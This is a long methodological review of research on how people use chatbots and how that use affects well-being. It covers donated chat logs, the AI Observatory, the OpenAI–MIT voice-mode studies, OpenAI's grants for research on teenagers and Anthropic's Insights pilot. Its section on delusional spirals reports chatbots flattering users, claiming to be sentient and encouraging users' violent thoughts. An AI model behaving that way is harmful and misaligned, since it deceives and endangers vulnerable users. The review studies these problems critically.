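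Donated conversations let researchers study companion apps that give them no access. For *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. They kept 145 after removing very short conversations and role play unrelated to the user's real identity. These suggest that Replika tends to ask distressed users questions and express care, while Character.AI's responses follow no dominant pattern. For comparison, GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice in a separate four-week study with 110 participants.

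Chu and colleagues describe these as differences between datasets, and the contrasts may not reflect differences between the products. Users chose which conversations to donate, and the files don't show how they had set up their characters. Excluding role play may also have left out much of what users normally do on Character.AI.

### Conversations from people who came to harm

Few ordinary donors will have had a crisis, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, looked for people who had. They advertised a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people in this situation, and journalists referred other participants. After excluding conversations in other languages, unreadable files and logs with no sign of delusions,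 they had 391,562 messages from 19 people, or about 20,600 per person. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, puts the number of conversations at 4,761.

The researchers used a Google model to label every message and checked a sample of 560 themselves. Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 users had expressed an intention to kill OpenAI employees, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

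No experiment could ethically have produced this evidence. But the study can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers selected people who had come to harm. It also has no comparison group. Chatbots flatter many users who never become delusional, so researchers would need equally long conversations from unharmed people to know whether 80% is unusual.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Conversations tended to continue much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, but Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could encourage excessive use or result from it. Still, a developer doesn't need to settle that question before stopping its chatbot from encouraging violence.

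### How donors can distort the results

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's 100,000 users are heavy users, and a researcher asks everyone to donate their conversation history. If 4% of the heavy users and 1% of the rest agree, the researcher gets histories from 400 heavy users and 900 others. Heavy users then make up 31% of donors, about three times their share of all users.

This changes the answers to other questions. Suppose half of heavy users confide in the chatbot about their problems, compared with a tenth of the rest. Then 14% of all users confide in it, but 22% of donors do (290 out of 1,300). Counting conversations instead of users also distorts the results. If each heavy user has ten times as many conversations as anyone else, heavy users supply 82% of the donated conversations but only 53% of all conversations on the service.

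Collecting more donations wouldn't make the donors more representative. At the same rates, asking a million people would produce 13,000 donors, and 31% of them would still be heavy users. The larger donation systems that some researchers have proposed would therefore need a way to correct for who takes part.

Researchers usually correct for this by giving each heavy donor less weight. In this example, weighting heavy users down to 10% of the sample recovers the true figure of 14%. But researchers need to know that heavy users make up 10% of all users, and usually only the developer knows that. The correction also assumes that heavy users who donate resemble those who refuse. A person who tells a chatbot about an affair every night is probably less willing to donate than one who uses it just as much to write software, and adjusting for amount of use can't correct for that difference.

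### The AI Observatory

Combining datasets makes it easier to see how much the results depend on their source. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes the AI Observatory as a public platform for independent evidence. The project pooled 85,633 turns from 24,521 conversations in seven existing datasets, including WildChat, public links to Grok conversations and data from the National Internet Observatory. About 5,000 people had these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, one of the project's leaders, told Guo that there was "no independent source to corroborate" what AI companies publish about use.

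The best-known result concerns Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that the Observatory team applied Anthropic's work-focused selection method to its own collection, which would have removed 48% of the conversations. Health or relationships came up in 44.2% of the removed conversations, compared with 31.2% in Anthropic's analysis. The figures were 16.7% and 2.4% for sexual content, and 27.5% and 5.66% for harassment and hate.

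Reports that filter out so much personal conversation could mislead researchers studying loneliness or dependence. But the share of Claude conversations that Anthropic discards could be quite different from 48%, because the Observatory's collection includes WildChat, whose anonymous users had an unusual number of sexual conversations. Anthropic also designed the index to answer economic questions. It told Guo that its reports focus on the questions its teams are studying, and that independent research matters.

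The Observatory also found differences between models that separate company reports can't easily show. People used Claude more for coding, ChatGPT more for homework, and Gemini more for social conversation and role play. They used Grok more for news and politics, and misinformation was concentrated in Grok conversations. These comparisons are less reliable than they look because the sources gathered users' conversations in different ways. Political conversations may be common in the Grok data partly because people like to share them in public.

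In the WildChat part of the collection, conversations grew longer between 2023 and 2025 and contained more small talk, which the researchers interpret as growing use for companionship. That would fit the donated histories, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found the strange spikes in activity in WildChat's later months. The donated histories are somewhat better evidence for the trend because they cover an average of nearly two years of use per person, although that group also changed as new users joined.

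### Privacy, bystanders and children

Software can remove a name from a conversation, but a description of someone's divorce, employer and rare illness may still identify them. Zhao, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that others could link a WildChat user's conversations through the coded IP address and browser details. Linking them helps researchers follow a person over time, but it also means one revealing conversation could identify the author of all the others. Zhao, Ren and colleagues still say that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to an individual, which seems too confident for a million conversations on a wide range of subjects.

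Other teams have been more careful. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a script that removed names and contact details on the participant's device before the upload. *Bowling with ChatGPT* does not share its data, which will be deleted within three years of the project's end. Withholding and deleting data protects donors, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the labels or asking new questions. As a compromise, the Observatory published its labels for each conversation but not the conversations themselves.

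Using a model to label conversations can itself create a privacy problem. The *Bowling* team chose GPT-4o partly because OpenAI already had the participants' conversations. Moore and colleagues used a Google model to label logs that came mostly from ChatGPT, so a second company's system processed some very sensitive material.

Donors can consent only for themselves. In the *Bowling* histories, 12.8% of turns (about 97,000 of the 756,000 analyzed) contained information about family or friends. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to help a sister with an eating disorder discloses her illness, and donating the history shares it with researchers without her consent. Asking everyone mentioned for permission would be impossible, and would often reveal to them what the user had said.

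Children are mostly absent from this research, at least officially. BlenderBot 3 admitted only adults, and the youngest age group in the *Bowling* study was 18 to 24. A co-author of OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT use told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that it also excluded minors. Yet a survey cited by Chu and colleagues found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly.

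These datasets probably include some children's conversations anyway. WildChat required no account, so there was no reliable way to tell users' ages. A person who was 18 when they donated their history in late 2025 would have been 15 in December 2022, and could legally consent as an adult to the study of messages they wrote as a child. A study that openly recruited teenagers would normally need their parents' permission, which would discourage teenagers who tell a chatbot things they hide from their parents.

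### From conversations to effects

A conversation log records what people typed, which often differs from how they felt or what they did next. Someone whose messages become sadder over six months may only have become more willing to talk about a sadness they already had. Someone who stops writing may have recovered, switched to Gemini or become too ill to type.

A clear pattern in the logs can have more than one explanation. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* disclosed personal data in 26% of turns when ChatGPT behaved in a human-like way, compared with 20% when it didn't. Its warmth may have encouraged them to confide. But ChatGPT is also more likely to say it is sorry after someone mentions a bereavement, and in that case the disclosure caused the warmth. The experiments in which researchers set the chatbot's manner don't have this problem.

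Studying changes to a model partly avoids this problem, because developers usually make them for reasons unrelated to any one user's mood. Researchers can compare people's conversations just before and after a change. GPT-4o would be a difficult case because it also brought new voice features, which may have attracted different uses. In the *Bowling* data, people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of turns in audio conversations and 13.7% of turns in other conversations.

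Logs are more useful when researchers also collect information about the people who supplied them. Chu and colleagues had questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness, so they could compare how chatbots responded to people at higher and lower risk. Repeating such questionnaires every month would show whether a person's conversations changed before their mood did. A team could also randomly assign half of its donors to switch off ChatGPT's memory for a month. The donated histories would show who had followed the instruction and how their conversations had changed, and the questionnaires would measure the effect on the donors.

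## The OpenAI–MIT studies: research done with the developer

Researchers who collect donated chat histories have to work with whoever volunteers. OpenAI can look up which thousand people sent ChatGPT the most voice messages on a given day, show them a questionnaire and compare their answers with months of their conversations, as it did in late 2024. It also set up ChatGPT accounts for a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab.

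Two papers came out together in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed ordinary use, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial. The same eleven people wrote both papers, four from OpenAI and seven from MIT.

### Classifiers in place of readers

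The analysis of ordinary use concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud in real time, because the researchers expected speech to encourage emotional use. They followed two groups. The "power users" had each ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the researchers tracked them from then on. The control users were a random sample of everyone who used the feature.

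To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. A language model answered up to 25 questions (which Phang and colleagues call "classifiers") about each conversation. It first answered five broad questions about loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If any answer was yes, it went on to narrower questions, such as whether the user had sought support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name like "honey". Skipping the narrower questions otherwise saved a lot of computing, because most conversations had little emotional content. The study kept the answers, linked to each user's internal account number, but none of the text.

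In total, the model made about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary that OpenAI wrote with MIT, describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". This figure probably refers to the classifications rather than separate conversations.

The researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples. They also compared the classifications with survey answers from about 400 users, and people who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. So the classifiers pick up something that users would recognise, but it is unclear how often a single label is wrong. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that a manual check of GPT-4o's labels found about a quarter were wrong.

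### How concentrated emotional use was

About 6,000 power users had more than 80% of their conversations in English, the only language the researchers analysed. Even in this group, most people triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The rates rose steeply in the top tenth, about 600 people. For a few users, more than half of their conversations contained a given sign of emotion.

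OpenAI and MIT concluded that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. That fairly describes the average conversation, but it can still involve many people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so if only 1 in 1,000 engaged with it emotionally, that would be 400,000 people. How rare it appears also depends on the definition. *Bowling* defined companionship more broadly and found it among most of its donors.

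The survey had 11 multiple-choice questions in a pop-up window, which 2,333 control users and 1,743 power users answered in November 2024. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but the differences were small, and only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones. The survey missed people who spoke to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened the website, and they may well have been the ones who treated it most like a companion.

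The researchers also looked at how individual power users changed over time. For each user with at least 14 days of activity, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but emotional use increased in a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had caused the increase or whether something had happened in these people's lives. OpenAI had the full conversations but didn't even collect users' gender, so its researchers were not much better able to answer this question than outsiders with donated chat histories.

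### Twenty-eight days with a special account

The trial was meant to fill gaps in the usage data. The team recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online panel, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 who finished received $100 each and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o.

The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT with Advanced Voice Mode switched off. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode with different system prompts, one for a professional, emotionally distant manner and one for a more expressive and responsive manner. Participants also had one of three tasks:

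- **Open-ended:** talk about anything they liked.
- **Personal:** follow a daily prompt such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for.
- **Non-personal:** follow a daily prompt such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology.

This gives nine conditions, with an average of 109 people in each.

The comparison between the two voices is cleaner than the one between voice and text. Text users got ChatGPT's default personality, so they differed from voice users in both the medium and the chatbot's manner. People in the voice groups could also still type, because the researchers couldn't turn off text for them.

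Only 39% of the people recruited finished the trial, compared with 91% of those who started Kirk's month of daily conversations. The smallest of the nine conditions had 99 people at the end, so dropout does not seem to have been much higher in any one condition than in the others. But different kinds of people may have left each group, and the results cover only those who stayed.

The trial helped explain a pattern in the usage data. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users showed no clear increase in these signs. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. An analyst with only the usage data, however much of it, could easily have concluded instead that speaking to a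 chatbot makes people more emotional.

### Two versions of the results

The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, although these advantages faded with heavy use. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended conversations.

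The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The joint summary on OpenAI's website still gives the earlier findings, including effects of voice and topic that the revised paper no longer supports.

The revised result is preferable because the first analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, even though the version they used affected how long they spent. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, users of the neutral voice 5.56 and users of the engaging voice 6.16. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. Comparing these two people brings back the differences between users that random assignment is meant to balance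 out.

The first version's statistics also look wrong. Its main regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, a figure that should be slightly smaller than the number of observations. Counting each participant five times (981 × 5 = 4,905) and subtracting the nine quantities the model estimated gives exactly 4,896. If the software did this, the results look far more certain than they are. For example, the p-value of 0.005 for the neutral voice's effect on loneliness could be about 0.2. Another analysis in the same version, which allowed for repeated answers from the same person, found no significant effects of voice or topic.

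Voice and topic may still make a difference despite the null result. With about 327 people per version, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any effect that had appeared by then and stayed constant. Still, Kirk's larger trial also found that a chatbot's manner had little effect on well-being within a month.

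### Minutes of use

The revised paper kept one main finding, that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version of ChatGPT they had. The table gives the size of this association in the paper's first version, adjusted for people's earlier scores. The averages for dependence and problematic use come from the end of the first week.

| Outcome and scale | Early average (standard deviation) | Difference with more daily use | Same difference in standard deviations |
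|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 (0.77) | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Socialising (0–5) | 3.23 (0.92) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 (0.73) | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 (0.35) | +0.04 | +0.11 |

"More daily use" here means one standard deviation more, because the researchers standardised the time people spent before running the regression. The associations are weak, especially for loneliness and socialising. The paper's graphs show minutes, so it is easy to misread the coefficients as the effect of one extra minute a day and conclude that 20 extra minutes went with 0.6 points more loneliness, which would be alarming on a scale from 1 to 4. The statistical significance of the associations is also open to the same doubt about counting people five times, although the revised paper still describes the pattern as consistent.

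Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it for as much longer as they liked. Because their time was not randomly assigned, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used ChatGPT more. People who socialised less at the start did go on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), which is some evidence for the second explanation. The 12-month study that Hedrih describes suggests that both can happen at once.

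Adjusting for earlier scores lets researchers compare people who were equally lonely at the start, but it doesn't account for what happened afterwards. Someone who goes through a break-up in the second week will probably end the month lonelier and may also spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness.

The randomised groups offer a rough test of whether time spent with ChatGPT is itself harmful. People assigned at random to the engaging voice spent 42% more time with ChatGPT than text users, but were not measurably worse off. This is weak evidence against a strong effect of time. However, the difference was less than two minutes a day, and the voice could have had some benefit that offset the harm. A better test would randomly assign some people to 5 minutes a day and others to 30.

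It would also be far more relevant to the heavy users people worry about. The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and almost 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. By contrast, each of OpenAI's power users had, on at least one day, sent more voice messages than almost anyone else in the world.

### The missing group without a chatbot

On average, participants became slightly less lonely during the trial, by 0.02 points a week, or about 0.08 points (0.1 standard deviations) over four weeks. They also socialised slightly less. Because every participant used ChatGPT, it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as possible causes, and people may also answer a loneliness questionnaire differently the fifth time they see it.

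In Zhao's deactivation experiment, giving up ChatGPT for two weeks also reduced loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations. This result deserves more weight than the fall in loneliness during the MIT trial, which could be cited to argue that using ChatGPT relieves loneliness. Zhao's figure is a difference between two randomised groups, while the trial's is only a change over time.

A separate randomised study by Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health and relationships. This makes a large average effect within a few weeks, positive or negative, less likely. Phang and colleagues say they would want a group without a chatbot if they ran their trial again, which would have been the easiest part to do without OpenAI.

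### What only OpenAI could supply

The analysis of ordinary use depended on OpenAI because only OpenAI could identify the heaviest users, survey them inside ChatGPT and link their answers to their conversations.

MIT could have done much of the trial without OpenAI: recruiting participants, assigning topics, sending out questionnaires, and having people use their own accounts and donate the conversations afterwards. MIT needed OpenAI to change the personality of Advanced Voice Mode inside the real app and to switch the feature off for the text group. OpenAI also removed personal data from the conversations before passing them to MIT. An outside team could build a similar talking chatbot on a commercial voice service, but it would lack ChatGPT's own memory, which was switched on in the trial.

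Only a developer can vary the product for its ordinary users, and OpenAI did not do this. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly one looking for harm. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't require a small trial. Meta had recruited more than 35,000 people for its deactivation experiment through their feeds. OpenAI had already reached thousands of users with a pop-up, and it could have invited users to a trial the same way.

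### The case for and against partnerships

The strongest argument for this kind of partnership is that both papers contain findings outsiders could not have produced, such as how unevenly emotional use is spread among the heaviest users. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI did not dictate the results. The researchers registered their questions before the trial, an ethics board approved it, and they reported that heavy use was linked to worse outcomes. The revision also dropped a finding that had made one of OpenAI's newer features look good.

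Four of the trial's eleven authors worked for OpenAI, whose product they were testing. The larger problem is that OpenAI decided whether the research would happen. A psychologist who wanted to study whether ChatGPT's memory makes people dependent, for example, would have had to persuade OpenAI before running a trial like this one. This trial can't answer that question because memory was switched on for all versions of the chatbot. If companies agree mostly to studies they are comfortable with, the public would get a skewed picture even if every published paper were honest.

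Outsiders also can't check much of the work. OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers, so anyone can run them on other conversations, but only OpenAI can rerun them on the original 3 million. Repeating the trial with a newer voice model would also require OpenAI's help. This dependence matters because the original results soon became dated. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, less than five months after the papers came out.

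### Grants for research on teenagers

Both studies excluded people who said they were under 18. To fill this gap, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would spend $5 million on independent research into how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with awards of up to $1 million (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026).

One criterion for choosing projects is "independence and credibility", which OpenAI defines as the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. Applicants must also disclose financial ties to industry. But a panel of OpenAI's own experts and advisers picks the winners, partly by how well a project complements the company's internal research agenda. The panel may also give preference to research involving ChatGPT. Grantees must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate,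 and a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it.

That last term is the weakest. A team that finds nothing, or finds something awkward, could send its report to OpenAI without anyone else hearing about it. This could happen without OpenAI suppressing anything, because academics often leave dull results unpublished. Making publication a condition of the grant would fix this with almost no downside.

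The company has since backed a project with better terms. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* (November 2026) commits $2 million to an international research network that will develop ways to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. The network's teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

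In its announcement of the teen grants, OpenAI offers no usage data and asks applicants to show that they can reach the people they want to study. It was due to notify successful applicants by 13 November 2026, but the announcement names no recipients, so it is too early to judge whether the promise of independence affected who got the money.

Matias and Epps (2025) had objected to an earlier programme on similar grounds in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*. They use "grantwashing" to mean giving small sums to research that can't succeed because companies withhold the information and resources it needs. OpenAI announced that programme in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). It offered up to $2 million in total and drew more than 1,000 applications.

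The complaint about small sums is less convincing for the teen grants. An award of $1 million could pay 3,000 participants the $100 that the MIT trial paid and leave $700,000 for staff, overheads and the safeguards that research with minors needs. That is enough for a trial with a proper control group that doesn't use a chatbot. The complaint about information is harder to answer, because neither a larger grant nor free use of the models, which OpenAI has also begun to offer, helps a team find the few teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours every night. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reports that a programme for academics was to start with 10,000 participants in the summer of 2026.

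SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) criticises the timing of the teen grants because OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers three weeks before it asked for research on them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the company automatically moves users to this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

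It would be unreasonable to hold back new protections for years until the research was finished, but OpenAI could have introduced the teen version to users in random order over a month or two while researchers measured how the early and late groups were doing. Even now, outsiders could learn a good deal by comparing users the software estimates to be just under 18 with those it estimates to be just over, because the two groups should be much alike but get different versions of ChatGPT. However, only OpenAI has the age estimates, and the grants don't include them.

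## The Anthropic Insights pilot: outside questions put to company data

In the studies with MIT, OpenAI's employees were co-authors, so the company had a say in the questions and the conclusions. Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2026, in which three outside groups wrote their own questions about how people use its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations for each group, and the groups analysed the results without reading any of the conversations.

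Anthropic announced the pilot on 26 August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A laboratory at Stanford University studied how people work with Claude, and one at the University of Oxford studied how they feel while using it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers. So far, only the Stanford group has published a full paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

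### From a question to a percentage

The pilot used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, which Anthropic's own researchers use to study conversations without reading them. Suppose a psychologist wants to know how often people tell Claude about personal problems. She writes a question, such as "Does the user describe a personal problem?", and a fixed set of answers. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and picks an answer. The software then counts the answers and gives her a percentage.

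She can also ask an open question, such as "What problem does the user describe?" Claude answers it in one sentence for each conversation. The software converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups sentences with similar numbers. Claude gives each group a name and a short description, such as "Users asked for advice about conflicts with a parent". The software withholds any group with too few conversations or accounts. For the rest, the psychologist sees the description, the size and how answers to different questions correlate, but never a conversation.

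Anthropic's appendix to the announcement (2026) describes how the pilot worked. The partnerships began in February. Anthropic's staff helped each group put its questions into a form the software could handle, then tested them on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, where the researchers could read the text and check Claude's answers. The groups had one more chance to revise their questions before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them.

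Anthropic then ran the questions on conversations from April and May. Its staff read every group description before releasing the results, and the researchers had about 60 days to analyse them and share a first draft. Anthropic paid for all the runs.

The samples came only from people with personal accounts, so they leave out companies' use of Claude. METR's sample was even narrower, covering users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, who had agreed to let the company train its models on their data.

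### What Anthropic could review

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the research on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say in the content, and the groups could publish findings that embarrassed it. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the drafts and says these concerned how the drafts described the software's methods.

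Accuracy is the ground a company could most easily abuse, by using it to dispute an interpretation it doesn't like. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. It published the exact results that the three groups had received, so anyone can reanalyse them, even if a group never finishes its paper. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers have no comparable safeguard against results going unpublished.

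Anthropic also decided which results to release. It shared most descriptions of misuse but altered or removed those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and told the researchers why. This affected less than 5% of each study's open-ended results:

| Study | Groups altered or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
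| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out a question that Anthropic withdrew because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. The decision may have been right, but it means the company removed more of Oxford's data than the table shows.

It is also not entirely clear which conversations Stanford did not receive. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed those that didn't comply with its usage policies, which would cover far more than tips for evading safeguards. The difference hardly matters for a study of how people work with Claude, but it could matter a great deal for a study of violent threats, because 4% of conversations is enough to contain every example of a rare harm.

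Anthropic chose the three groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to tolerate the problems of a pilot. This made sense for a first attempt, though it favoured people on good terms with the company. Anthropic has since published a form on which any researcher can express interest. It hasn't decided how far to expand the programme, which it found slow and expensive to run.

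Before publishing the results, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit, and couldn't identify anyone. They did work out that one group of conversations involved a particular open-source program, because the description echoed the program's own text.

In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group. This will protect people better, but it will also hide uncommon experiences. If the minimum were 1,000 users, a problem that came up in 1 of every 500 conversations would never get its own group in a sample of 250,000 conversations, because only about 500 of them would mention it.

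### Whether this was a first

Anthropic believes that outsiders had never before "run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data", though academics, including the MIT researchers, had worked with such data. The Harvard economist David Deming co-wrote OpenAI's large study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). According to the Harvard Gazette, OpenAI's chief economist proposed the project when Deming was presenting other research at the company.

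More joint work followed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which had a co-author at the University of Toronto, studied Claude conversations. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked the records of ChatGPT's business customers to employees' roles and companies' finances.

Company employees co-wrote all these papers, whereas the Stanford paper's five authors all work at Stanford. Anthropic's claim therefore seems right if "independent" means that outsiders chose the questions and wrote the conclusions. Saying that they "ran" the studies somewhat overstates their role, since Anthropic operated the software.

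The BlenderBot 3 conversations that Meta published in 2023 are a partial precedent for the pilot. Anyone could read and study them, but they came from a public demonstration, while the pilot covered a product that people use every day.

### What people bring to Claude

Shao and colleagues measured up to 17 attributes of each of 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. They wanted to know what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep and where things go wrong. Several of their headline percentages refer to only some of the conversations, so the last column converts them to shares of the whole sample.

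| Finding | Reported share | Share of what | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is consequential or high-stakes | 56% | Conversations with a task to assess | About 37% |
| The user leads and Claude assists | 72% | Conversations with a rating for control | About 71% |
| Claude teaches the user something | 67% | Conversations in which the user wants to learn | About 47% |
| Something impedes the user's progress ("friction") | 49.7% | All conversations | 49.7% |
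| The user actively tries to fix the problem | 78.7% | Conversations with friction | About 39% |

The conversion changes the first result most. Anthropic announced it as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations had no task to assess, so the true share is closer to a third. "Consequential" is also a broad category, and the instructions to Claude give a client email that needs careful wording as an example. Only 12% of the assessed tasks reached the top level, which includes contracts and regulatory filings.

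The results bear on the worry that people rely on chatbots too much. The share of conversations in which users took Claude's output as it was fell as the stakes rose, from 21% for the most trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious. Conversations about serious tasks were also nearly twice as long, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. People evidently take more trouble when more depends on the answer. But the study didn't measure whether Claude's answers were correct, so it can't show whether users took enough trouble.

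It is also hard to tell what users were doing when they didn't change the output. Between the second-highest and highest levels of stakes, the share of conversations in which people mainly reworked Claude's text fell from 60% to 52%, while the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as users checking the output more closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that the same shift might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Reading a few dozen of the conversations would probably show which interpretation is better, but they couldn't do that.

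### Two unfinished studies

The Oxford project is the closest of the three to research on psychosocial outcomes. According to Anthropic's summary of the early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, and to become more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. States such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were also related to one another much as they were in a separate study of ordinary internet browsing.

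These are associations, and causation could run in either direction, because a cheerful user invites warm replies. Claude also had to infer people's feelings from what they typed.

METR's study has less to do with users' well-being, but its method shows what transcripts can and can't measure. METR's experiments on whether AI speeds up programmers had trouble with selection bias, so METR (2026) proposed also looking at records of ordinary use. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had already tried this on a small scale. It calculates a time-savings factor by dividing the estimated time a task would take without AI by the estimated time with AI. For example, a task that would have taken three hours and took one has a factor of 3.

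Nobody observes how long a task would have taken without AI, so in the pilot Claude estimates it. METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a consistent bias. If Claude estimated exactly twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and every time-savings factor would be twice as large as it should be. Comparing newer and older Claude models, as METR is doing, avoids some of this problem as long as the estimates are wrong by the same factor for both. Early results suggest that newer models save more time.

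In early December, Anthropic's page still described both groups as completing their write-ups.

### Errors that nobody can see

Every number from the pilot depends on Claude labelling conversations correctly, and nobody checked its labels against the conversations themselves. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks when they use the software. The outside groups couldn't, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for each revision, so they had to find their mistakes using WildChat instead.

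The Stanford group labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with Claude's. At first Claude's labels matched theirs 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the questions until all the labels matched. Because they tested the rewritten questions on the same conversations they had used to revise them, the perfect score is poor evidence of how accurate Claude would be on others. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be weak evidence, because a classifier that is wrong 26% of the time still gets all ten right about once in 20 attempts.

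The group also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly Claude spread its answers over the available options. If p stands for the share of conversations that get each answer and K for the number of possible answers, the score is

H = −Σ p log p / log K

The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. Most questions scored well, including four listed in the paper that scored 0.75 to 0.80. This check can identify questions that are useless because Claude always gives the same answer, but it can't show that the answers are right, since a program that picked answers at random would score almost exactly 1.

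WildChat was also a poor place to test questions meant for Claude. Its users write more casually and creatively than Claude's, and Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data.

One cause of such errors is a question that forces an answer. In an example from Anthropic's guidance to the groups, Claude is asked for the user's attitude to running, and might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it because they seem to prefer sitting down. Likewise, if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them. Researchers can avoid this by offering "nothing notable" as an answer.

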